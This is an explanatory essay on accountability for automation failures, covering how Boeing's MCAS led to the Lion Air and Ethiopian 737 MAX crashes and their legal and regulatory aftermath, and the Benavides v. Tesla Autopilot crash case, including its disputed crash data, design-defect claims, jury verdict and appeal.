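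In the original design, one command could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, out of a possible 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft needed more correction at low speeds, and in March 2016 Boeing raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees. A full command now took about nine seconds. The limit applied to each command separately, not to their total. If pilots corrected too little in between, two commands could turn the stabiliser as far as it would go, compared with seven under the original limit.

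### Pilots as the safeguard

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has manufacturers sort possible failures by severity. A "major" failure, which might increase the crew's workload or reduce their control, may occur at most once in 100,000 flight hours. A "hazardous" failure may occur at most once in 10 million hours, and a "catastrophic" one at most once in a billion. Boeing classed a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as major.

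The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this rating after the crashes. According to its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed, consistent with FAA guidance, that pilots would readily recognise the movement, could counter it with the normal controls without exceptional skill or strength, would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column, and would carry out any emergency procedure they had memorised. The relevant procedure, for a "runaway stabiliser", included setting two cutout switches that disconnect the electric trim motor, which also stops MCAS.

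KNKT found that Boeing followed guidance assuming pilots would respond within three seconds. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated false activations, but judged them no worse than a single one because they expected pilots to correct each in turn.

Boeing tested its assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate the sensor failure that might cause that movement, so the test pilots did not face the other alarms that a bad sensor sets off. KNKT is inconsistent about whether Boeing also simulated the larger movement that MCAS could command at low speed. It reports in one passage that pilots tried this command and rated it minor, and in another that Boeing simulated only the 0.6-degree movement.

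The House Transportation Committee's 2020 *Final Committee Report* describes a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and called the result catastrophic. The committee criticised Boeing for withholding this from the FAA.

The major rating also exempted Boeing from two detailed analyses required only for worse failures. One traces the effects of each component's failure, and the other works backwards from an accident to its possible causes. Either would probably have drawn attention to the single sensor. The numerical limit for a hazardous failure might not have done so on its own, because past 737 flights had roughly met it. Boeing counted 25 stall warnings on 737s, mostly caused by faulty angle-of-attack sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours, which is about the limit of one in 10 million hours.

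### Three crews with the same problem

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because an American repair company had miscalibrated it. On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the captain's control column began shaking just after take-off, which is the standard warning of a stall. His airspeed and altitude readings also disagreed with the first officer's, and then MCAS began lowering the nose.

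The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 activations, to recognise a runaway stabiliser and use the cutout switches. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped by noticing that the aircraft was diving while the captain was reaching for a checklist. After landing, the captain reported the disagreeing instruments but not the stall warning or his use of the switches. Maintenance staff worked on other parts, and the aircraft flew again the next morning with the same sensor.

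Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with 189 people on board. Its crew did not know what had happened the night before. The captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first MCAS activation, faster than the assumed three seconds, but he did not use the trim switches until MCAS had been moving the stabiliser for ten seconds. He was responding to the heavy control column, not to MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the flight manual. The procedure for a runaway stabiliser described one that keeps moving, but this one stopped whenever he trimmed and started again later. The noise of the shaking column may also have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel turning.

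Lowering the flaps stopped MCAS for a while, but the crew retracted them again, apparently without realising that the flaps had stopped it. Over about the next six minutes, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times. The captain kept countering it while the first officer looked for and then read a checklist for unreliable airspeed. About a minute before the crash, the captain handed over control without explaining how much nose-up trim the aircraft needed. The flight recorder shows that the trim setting was 5.4 at the start of the sequence that followed. Lower settings mean more nose-down trim.

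| Seconds before the recording ended | Automatic nose-down trim | Setting afterwards | First officer's nose-up trim | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 seconds | 3.4 | 1 second | Not given |
| 39 | 3 seconds | 2.9 | 5 seconds, in two inputs | 65 pounds |
| 27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 | 2 seconds | 82 pounds |
| 11 | 4 seconds | 0.3 | 2 seconds | 93 pounds |

The pull eventually reached 103 pounds (47 kilograms). Certification rules allow at most 75 pounds, even for a short effort with both hands.

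Airlines had received instructions about this kind of failure before Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. According to the NTSB, which drew on Ethiopia's preliminary report, the first automatic command lasted nine seconds and the captain only partly corrected it. After a second command, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the instructions required. But the stabiliser was still too far nose-down, and with the motor disconnected they had to turn it by hand, which did not work. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS lowered the nose again. All 157 people on board died.

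Investigators still disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew's actions mattered. Ethiopia's final report named only MCAS as the probable cause, according to Flightradar24. The NTSB replied that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The same article notes that regulators had ordered airlines to give pilots instructions but had not required formal training. The NTSB may be right that the crew could have recovered, but Boeing's safety assessment relied on almost every crew doing so, including crews who were confused and frightened.

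KNKT observes that the certification rules leave human error out of the probability analysis, even though manufacturers often rely on the crew to contain a failure. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a bad sensor triggers MCAS once in 10 million flight hours and that the aircraft crashes if the crew fails to cope. Crews would have to cope 99% of the time to keep such crashes to one in a billion hours, the limit for catastrophic failures. Three crews faced the failure on the MAX, and two of them crashed. Three flights are too few to estimate a rate, but if crews failed only 1% of the time, the chance of two or more crashes in three flights would be about 1 in 3,400.

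The pilots' first reactions were often fast enough. The mistake was to treat a quick pull on the column as evidence that a pilot would also understand the problem. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA for better predictions of how pilots respond, not for faster pilots. Its seven recommendations included having manufacturers consider every alarm a failure might set off when they make those predictions. It also wanted better methods for testing the predictions, and cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already warned that there was no way to estimate how likely human error was with a particular design.

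### Recorders and investigators

Investigators could reconstruct these flights because airliners carry two crash-resistant recorders, one for flight data and one for cockpit sound. According to *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018*, divers recovered Lion Air's data recorder on 1 November 2018, three days after the crash, but did not recover the voice recorder until 14 January 2019. The data recorder also held data from the previous day's flight, so KNKT could compare how two crews handled the same fault on the same aircraft. This comparison helped to show that the problem went beyond one pilot's mistakes.

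On 7 November, six days after the data recorder was recovered, the FAA used the findings to issue an emergency directive that described the failure and instructed pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The directive again relied on pilots and left MCAS unchanged, and the Ethiopian crash followed four months later.

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets the rules for air accident investigations. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the work, and the country that designed the aircraft takes part. Other countries can offer expertise. The ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* describes Australia's appointment of a representative to the Lion Air inquiry. Investigations aim to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability, so witnesses have less reason to hide mistakes. KNKT still criticised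 everyone involved, including the airline, its mechanics, Boeing and the FAA.

Independence from the regulator matters too. The NTSB told the U.S. Senate that it neither sets operating standards nor certifies people or equipment. It could therefore criticise the FAA's guidance without defending an earlier decision of its own. But it had a national connection to Boeing, as Ethiopia had to its airline. Such connections are a good reason to let each country publish its disagreements. When Ethiopia left the American comments out of its final report, the NTSB (2022) published them itself. In further comments, it argued that a bird had probably struck the Ethiopian aircraft's sensor and that the investigators had left out evidence of this. Good flight-recorder data established when the sensor failed and what MCAS did next, but not how to divide responsibility between the crew and the design.

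### Boeing employees working for the FAA

The FAA has never had enough staff to check every part of a new airliner. American law lets it delegate some of the work, and in 2009 it authorised Boeing to choose employees who would make certain findings on the FAA's behalf, such as that a design met a particular airworthiness standard. These employees act for the FAA and under its supervision, which distinguishes the arrangement from self-certification, although Boeing pays their salaries. A government audit in 2011 found that at one manufacturer, such delegates had made about 90% of the compliance decisions for a new design.

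The FAA was supposed to handle the most safety-critical matters itself, so its staff needed to know which matters those were. Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff that MCAS had become more powerful, and it updated one description of the system. But it did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment, so the FAA specialists responsible for flight controls may not have known about the change. KNKT blamed Boeing for the missing documentation and the FAA for inadequate supervision.

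In March 2016, the month it raised the limit, Boeing began proposing to leave MCAS out of the flight manual and the list of differences that pilots would study. It argued that the function worked in the background and that existing procedures covered a failure. The FAA agreed after discussions that left out the kind of failure that later occurred, and nobody recorded the reasoning in the minutes.

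Delegation made these omissions easier, but ending it would not have been enough, because the assumptions about pilots came from the FAA's own guidance. Government engineers applying that guidance might well have accepted the same rating.

### The redesign and the 2020 law

Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors. It cannot operate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, according to testimony by the FAA's deputy head reported by Air101 (2019). The error was 21 degrees on the Lion Air aircraft and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, so neither would have triggered the new version. Flying without MCAS is much less dangerous than a false activation. Boeing also limited MCAS to one activation for each false reading and ensured that pilots could always overpower it with the control column.

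These changes put the protection inside the device, where it works before a pilot understands what is happening. The FAA also required MAX pilots to complete simulator training before they could return to service, a requirement Boeing had designed the aircraft to avoid.

Congress changed the certification process in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about the design and possible failures of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew. The FAA must approve the individual manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and the Act prohibits managers from putting undue pressure on them. The agency must also itself check assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings that depend on them. This last change is the most relevant to MCAS, but it will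 help only if the FAA has specialists who can do the checking.

The Act also barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying any airliner without a modern system for ranking cockpit alerts. This was close to what the NTSB had wanted. Boeing had not finished certifying two other versions of the MAX by the deadline, so Congress exempted them but required other safety improvements, including a further check on the angle of attack.

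### Countries that relied on the FAA

Few countries have the resources to examine a foreign airliner from scratch, so most rely heavily on the authority where the manufacturer is based. Car regulators have comparable arrangements for recognising one another's approvals. Indonesian law requires local validation of an imported aircraft design's foreign certificate. Indonesia's four inspectors, a leader and specialists in engines, electronics and flight testing, visited Boeing for ten days in April 2017, a month after the FAA had approved the MAX. Inspectors from Malaysia, Japan and the United Arab Emirates were there for the same purpose.

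Boeing's presentation included MCAS, so these regulators heard of it before most pilots did. But they had little time, and the Indonesians had to ask for more time to discuss their additional requirements. The resulting list of nine items included bilingual signs, electrical systems and landing on water, but nothing specifically about flight controls. Indonesia completed its validation in May 2017. Several approvals of the same aircraft can look independent even when they all rely on one safety assessment.

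Foreign regulators acted more independently after the second crash. China and Indonesia grounded their airlines' MAX fleets on 11 March 2019, the day after the accident. The European Union, Britain, Australia and Singapore followed on 12 March. The FAA did not ground the plane until 13 March, when it cited new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage that linked the two crashes. The other countries could act without any power over Boeing because each controlled its own airspace and airlines.

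Foreign regulators also stopped treating the FAA's approval as sufficient. The FAA cleared the redesigned aircraft in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding. European regulators completed a separate review in January 2021 and decided to let pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker. Canada allowed this too. China did not approve the changes until December 2021. These reviews delayed airlines and cost them money, but regulators used them to examine matters they had largely taken on trust when they first validated the aircraft.

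### Who answered for the crashes

In January 2021, American prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading the FAA about MCAS. The charge did not cover the system's design. Prosecutors agreed to drop the case after three years if Boeing paid about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and improved its compliance with fraud laws. They had not consulted the victims' families, and in 2022 a federal judge, Reed O'Connor, ruled that this violated the families' rights. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for the families, gives their view in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026).

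Two days before the agreement was due to expire in January 2024, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight. In May, prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. O'Connor rejected the terms of the plea. In 2025, under a new administration, the Justice Department negotiated another deal that no longer required a guilty plea. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists its terms: $444.5 million more for the families, a $243.6 million fine and $455 million for Boeing's compliance, safety and quality programmes. The $444.5 million comes to about $1.3 million for each person killed.

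O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, although he thought the deal failed to secure "the necessary accountability". WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) explains that he considered himself bound by earlier cases. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026 and refused in May to rehear the case, as Curley (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*. Boeing therefore avoided a criminal conviction, although it paid large sums.

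Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the MAX, who had dealt with the FAA over training. They accused him of deceiving the agency about MCAS. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him how MCAS had changed and that he was a scapegoat, which Elish would call a moral crumple zone. A jury acquitted him in March 2022. Boeing had already admitted in its 2021 agreement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA.

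Families obtained compensation more easily. Boeing settled most of their claims, and in 2021 it accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in exchange for the families giving up punitive damages. The remaining trials were about how much it owed. Lecourrier.vn's *Crash d'un 737 MAX* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a jury awarded $29 million to the family of an Irish engineer who had worked for the United Nations. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* describes the case as the third to reach a federal jury in Illinois. Juries in compensation trials can value a family's loss, but they have little reason to decide who approved the single sensor.

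Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle the SEC's accusation that it had misled investors about the MAX, and its former chief executive paid $1 million. But in July 2026 an appeals court overturned a ruling that had allowed shareholders to sue as a group, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*.

The FAA paid no comparable penalty. In 1984, in a case involving an older Boeing airliner, the Supreme Court held that the government could not be sued over the FAA's choice to spot-check a manufacturer's work instead of inspecting all of it. That rule lets the agency decide how to use its limited staff without facing a lawsuit after every crash. It also leaves Congress, rather than the courts, as the main body that can hold the FAA accountable for delegating too much.

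## Benavides v. Tesla and the crash record held by the manufacturer

Like Boeing, Tesla relied on a person to correct its automation, but Tesla drivers had far less training than airline pilots. Its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, could steer a car and control its speed, but the driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over. On 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot ran a stop sign and hit a parked car, which then struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible. Important evidence came from a crash record that Tesla had told the court it did not have.

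### What the car detected, and when

Judge Beth Bloom of the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts before the trial in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). George McGee was driving home on a mostly unlit two-lane road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour on this kind of road, but McGee used the accelerator to reach 62. Autopilot kept steering, and the dashboard displayed an alert that the cruise control would no longer brake. About a minute later, as the car approached a T-junction, he was reaching down for his phone, which he had dropped.

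The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but sounded no warning. Its forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking could both work at up to 90 miles an hour, but neither activated. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot aborted and displayed a visual alert, but the driver was looking at the floor. The car did not record why Autopilot aborted.

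At 62 miles an hour, a car covers 91 feet a second. McGee admitted that he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been watching the road. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes a video made from the car's data, in which the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away. According to the court's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate, also claimed that the car's radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away.

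The last column of the table shows how long remained before the car had to start braking fully to stop in time. It assumes a dry road and hard braking, which would stop the car in about 157 feet.

| Event | Distance from impact | Time to impact | Time left to start full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The junction is in clear view of the driver | 1,000 feet | 11 seconds | 9.3 seconds |
| Radar detects the Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs | 350 feet | 3.8 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
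| The video shows a vehicle detected | 170 feet | 1.9 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Autopilot aborts | 150 feet | 1.65 seconds | None |
| The video shows a pedestrian detected | 116 feet | 1.3 seconds | None |

Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury that the data was "amazingly helpful" because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs' experts agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash, and that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent it. The plaintiffs' lawyers used the same video, which showed the car planning a path straight through the Tahoe, to argue that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn McGee.

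The two arguments are compatible because the 11 seconds show that McGee was careless and the 1.9 seconds show that the car had information it did not use. But 1.9 seconds was very little time. If the car had braked hard within a tenth of a second of detecting the Tahoe at 170 feet, it might just have stopped, and braking a little later would still have made the crash less severe. A warning at that distance would have achieved much less, because a driver who took 1.5 seconds to respond would still have hit the Tahoe at about 55 miles an hour. The same driver could have stopped if warned at 350 feet, so the plaintiffs' claim about the radar was very important to their argument that the car should have warned McGee.

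### Why the car did not brake

The experts never settled why the car failed to brake. Tesla argued that it had designed emergency braking to prevent collisions with a vehicle travelling ahead in the same lane, not with the side of a stationary one. It also argued that no evidence showed any other car would have stopped. The sides also disagreed about whether McGee had disabled the automatic braking by pressing the accelerator.

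The plaintiffs' experts could not fully explain it either. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer, thought the likely reasons included the angle of the Tahoe, the lighting and the Tesla's speed. Mary Cummings, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed independently, because the systems depended on each other in ways an outsider could not see.

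Unlike Knight's router and Boeing's MCAS, Autopilot used machine learning to recognise objects. Cummings pointed out that, according to the owner's manual, Tesla labelled only barriers on or near major highways for the car's vision system to recognise. She concluded that Autopilot effectively could not detect some obstacles on smaller roads. This cannot fully explain the crash, though it may be true in general, because the car did detect the Tahoe and the end of the road.

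The record showed what the car had detected and done, but not why its software had responded as it did. To find out, investigators would probably have needed to run the same software on the same inputs and see what changed its response. The court did not require this. Under Florida law, the plaintiffs had to show that a defect was, more likely than not, a substantial cause of their injuries, even if it was not the only or main one. They could therefore focus on choices Tesla had made long before the crash, such as where drivers could use Autopilot and how the car checked their attention.

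### The missing snapshot

After a crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer normally compiles its data into a package called a *collision snapshot* and sends it to the company. Tesla can use the snapshot to make a video of what the car detected and planned. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, McGee's car uploaded its snapshot immediately after the crash, and Tesla's servers confirmed they had received it. The car then marked its copy for deletion, which was standard practice. This left Tesla with the only copy that anyone could easily read.

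About two months later, David Riso, an investigator from the Florida Highway Patrol, took the car's touchscreen computer and its Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre. One of Tesla's lawyers had arranged the visit. A technician gave Riso some data from the touchscreen computer and told him it was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. Moore explained that switching on the Autopilot computer could start automatic updates and endanger the snapshot.

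The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla found video from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. Tesla said it normally finds a snapshot by searching for the identification number of the Autopilot computer or of the trip. Both searches failed, so it concluded that the car had never sent one. At a hearing in May 2024, Tesla said it had no further data.

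In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained both computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected and worked from a copy of its contents instead. That October he found the snapshot data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its servers all along.

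The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to destroy it. They asked Bloom to rule in their favour without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. A software engineer on the Autopilot team had testified that someone at Tesla had probably acted to delete the company's copy. Smith said that Tesla had been "clumsy" but had not acted improperly, and that it would never have hidden evidence that helped its case.

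In her April 2025 sanctions order, Bloom called Tesla's failure to find and produce the data negligent, but she was not persuaded that the company had deliberately withheld it or tried to destroy it. She noted that the plaintiffs now had everything they had asked for, three months before the trial. She therefore refused the severe penalties they wanted and ordered Tesla to pay their costs for recovering and analysing the data.

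Bloom applied a demanding standard because the plaintiffs wanted to win the central issue without a trial. Her ruling means they did not prove intent. But even a negligent search could have had the same effect as deliberate destruction. If the Highway Patrol had thrown away the computers, or if an update had overwritten the data, the jury would never have seen the video. After the Lion Air crash, by contrast, Indonesian investigators did not depend on Boeing for a copy of the flight data. The United Nations' 2026 rules for automated driving require data recorders. A new European Union directive also lets courts presume a product was defective if its maker fails to disclose relevant evidence.

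Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to its cars' data and that he could not recover a snapshot from a similar crash today. Tighter security may protect owners from hackers and thieves, but it also makes crash victims more dependent on the manufacturer for that data.

### Design defects

The plaintiffs sued under strict liability, so they had to prove that the car was defective, but not that Tesla had been careless. American courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in another way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the *risk-utility test*, the plaintiff has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

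Florida's Supreme Court has held that plaintiffs do not have to prove an alternative design, which helps them considerably in a case about complex software. Cummings could not specify how Tesla should have designed the braking system, and said that was a question for its engineers. Under the consumer-expectation test, she only had to support the claim that a reasonable driver would have expected the car to brake or sound a warning. However, consumers may expect things that no manufacturer can yet provide, especially if advertising has raised their hopes. The law limits this problem somewhat by not requiring manufacturers to make products incapable of causing injury.

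One alleged defect was that drivers could use Autopilot on unsuitable roads. In the owner's manual, Tesla said that Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, was only for highways and limited-access roads, and warned drivers not to use it where there might be pedestrians. But McGee was able to use it on a rural road with junctions and people walking along it. Tesla could have prevented this with a *geofence*, a pre-set limit based on location. The car already had data on the type of road it was on and used this to restrict its speed. General Motors limited its own system, Super Cruise, to suitable highways, and in 2017 the NTSB had recommended such limits to Tesla and five other manufacturers.

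Tesla replied that industry guidance left it to drivers to decide when to use this kind of system. It also argued that Super Cruise needed stricter limits because drivers could take their hands off the wheel. Bloom thought a jury could reasonably disagree. She pointed out that Tesla did not leave everything to the driver, since it already blocked Autopilot when a door was open or a seat belt was unfastened.

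The plaintiffs also argued that the car did too little to check whether the driver was paying attention. It measured the turning force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel and gave warnings if it did not detect them. It did detect McGee's hands in the last 20 seconds before the crash, so Tesla argued that any delay in its warnings was irrelevant. The plaintiffs saw this as evidence of the design's flaw, because a driver could keep a hand on the wheel while looking at the floor. Cummings thought a system that watched the driver's face would have worked better. The plaintiffs seem right about this, since the car did not measure attention directly.

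Bloom dismissed two other claims before the trial. The first alleged a *manufacturing defect*, a fault that makes one item differ from its intended design. The plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's car differed from others of its model. They suggested that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects, but Bloom did not accept the technology's novelty as a reason to let the claim proceed. The second claim alleged that Tesla had negligently misled people about Autopilot. She dismissed it because Florida law required the victims themselves to have relied on Tesla's statements.

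### Whether Tesla warned drivers adequately

A product can also be defective because its maker did not adequately warn people of its dangers. Manufacturers do not have to warn about obvious dangers, and Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without watching the road. Bloom decided that the relevant question was instead whether people would realise that it was dangerous to rely on Autopilot to prevent a collision.

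McGee knew that he was responsible for driving safely, but he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. In a Tesla survey of 675 drivers in Germany, 47 (7%) thought the car could drive itself. Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. There was no evidence that McGee had heard any of Musk's statements, but Bloom considered them relevant to what an ordinary consumer might believe.

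The car displayed messages telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Bloom considered these messages closer to instructions than warnings because they did not mention the risk of injury or death. The owner's manual repeatedly mentioned that risk, but McGee had never read it. Under Florida law, not reading the warnings would normally defeat the claim. But the plaintiffs argued that Tesla was partly to blame because it provided the manual on the car's touchscreen, where the warnings were hard to find. Bloom left the jury to decide.

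This was the weaker of the plaintiffs' two main theories. McGee already knew that Autopilot would not stop at stop signs, and he admitted detecting them was his job. A clearer warning might have made him less confident about parked cars, but it seems unlikely to have stopped him from reaching for his phone.

### Twenty-three strikeouts

The car's log provided much better evidence that Tesla could have done something about McGee's inattention. If a driver ignored repeated warnings, Autopilot shut off for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. But a "drive" ended when the driver put the car in park, so he could pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and turn Autopilot on again, which took him two and a half minutes on average.

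Moore found that McGee used Autopilot for 84% to 91% of his driving time and received a warning about every 10 miles. He had roughly one strikeout on each of his 100-mile trips between Boca Raton and his home. On the trip that ended in the crash, he had one strikeout and five audible warnings before he crashed, and one more warning would have caused another strikeout. Tesla had recorded all this but had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot or given him more training.

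At Knight and Citigroup, staff overlooked alerts among many messages. Tesla did not need anyone to read McGee's log, because the car could have counted his strikeouts and suspended Autopilot for longer each time. Moore proposed a one-week suspension after each strikeout, which Tesla later introduced. McGee made two or three trips a week, so under that rule, if he had continued to get a strikeout on every trip, he would have had Autopilot for only about one trip a week.

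Tesla replied that longer suspensions would have changed the timing of all the later strikeouts, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been unavailable on the day of the crash. Bloom found this persuasive but thought it affected only how much weight the jury should give Moore's opinion. She pointed out that McGee would either have improved his behaviour to avoid suspensions or have lost Autopilot much more often. He clearly disliked driving without it, so either outcome would have made the crash less likely.

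It is harder to say what would have happened that evening. Drivers without Autopilot also drop their phones, and some had run the same stop sign. Cummings conceded that it was speculative whether McGee would have used his phone if Autopilot had been unavailable. But without it, he would have had to steer himself, and he could not have looked away for long without drifting out of his lane. The log shows that Tesla's rule did not work for this driver, but it cannot prove that a better rule would have saved Benavides Leon.

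The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, later found a similar problem across many crashes. It concluded that Autopilot's capabilities encouraged drivers to trust it, but its controls did not do enough to keep them attentive. Tesla recalled cars with Autopilot in response but still did not restrict the system to suitable roads. NHTSA then counted 20 more crashes and opened a new investigation into whether the recall was adequate.

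### How the jury divided the fault

Tesla had usually succeeded in blaming drivers. It had won two earlier trials and settled at least four other cases before trial. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and was himself suing Tesla. The victims in Key Largo, by contrast, had done nothing to cause the crash. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer.

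The jury deliberated for less than a day and assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies that the jury valued the total harm at about $129 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in *punitive damages*, meant to punish a defendant and deter others, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* gives the original verdict as $329 million because it includes McGee's share of the compensation. McGee was not a defendant at the trial because he had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed amount.

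It seems fair that most of the fault went to McGee. He had 11 seconds to see the junction and could easily have stopped, so he is not a good example of Elish's moral crumple zone. But Tesla knew that its customers became inattentive and had practical ways to reduce the danger, so his carelessness did not excuse the company's. The exact percentages are much harder to defend, because there is no formula for comparing a driver's momentary carelessness with years of design decisions. Another jury might reasonably have assigned Tesla 20% or 50%.

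The verdict also gives little indication of which evidence persuaded the jurors. Someone familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the missing data had probably affected the outcome significantly. If so, the jury may have punished Tesla partly for how it handled the record, as well as for how it designed the car. Juries do not have to explain their reasoning, so engineers cannot tell from the verdict whether a geofence, better driver monitoring or longer suspensions would have been enough.

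### The appeal

In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that the car was not defective, that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries, and that the evidence about the missing data, Musk's statements and other crashes had unfairly prejudiced the jury. It also asked her to reduce the damages if she upheld the finding of liability.

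The dispute over punitive damages depends partly on how fault was divided. Tesla argued that Florida law either allowed no punitive damages in this case or capped them at three times Tesla's share of the compensation, about $128 million. If the cap applied to the full $129 million in compensation, it would be $387 million, well above the jury's punitive award. Tesla also argued that the US Constitution limited punitive damages to the amount of its share of the compensation, and that the total compensation should be no more than $69 million. If Tesla had won all its arguments about money but remained 33% liable, it would have owed about $23 million in compensation and no punitive damages.

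Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026. She found that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments for setting it aside. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which covers federal courts in Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce supported Tesla, arguing that the verdict could discourage innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). The attorneys general of the same three states asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least apply the three-to-one cap (凤凰网, 2026, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both effects are plausible. The verdict gives manufacturers a reason to add geofences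 and monitor drivers better, but unpredictable punitive damages could deter them from selling systems that prevent more crashes than they cause.

In September the plaintiffs told the court that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November 2026 Curley reported that the appeal was still pending and that Tesla was still urging the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash. If the judges accept that argument, manufacturers will find it easier to avoid liability by pointing to the driver's duty to supervise. If they only reduce the punitive damages, Tesla will still be liable for how it designed that supervision.

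## The 2026 United Nations rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 in Geneva, the United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) approved the first worldwide rules for vehicles that, unlike Teslas on Autopilot, can drive without anyone watching the road. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the supporters. WP.29 approved nearly the same requirements twice, as UN Regulation No. 185 and as Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because its members belong to two treaties that work differently.

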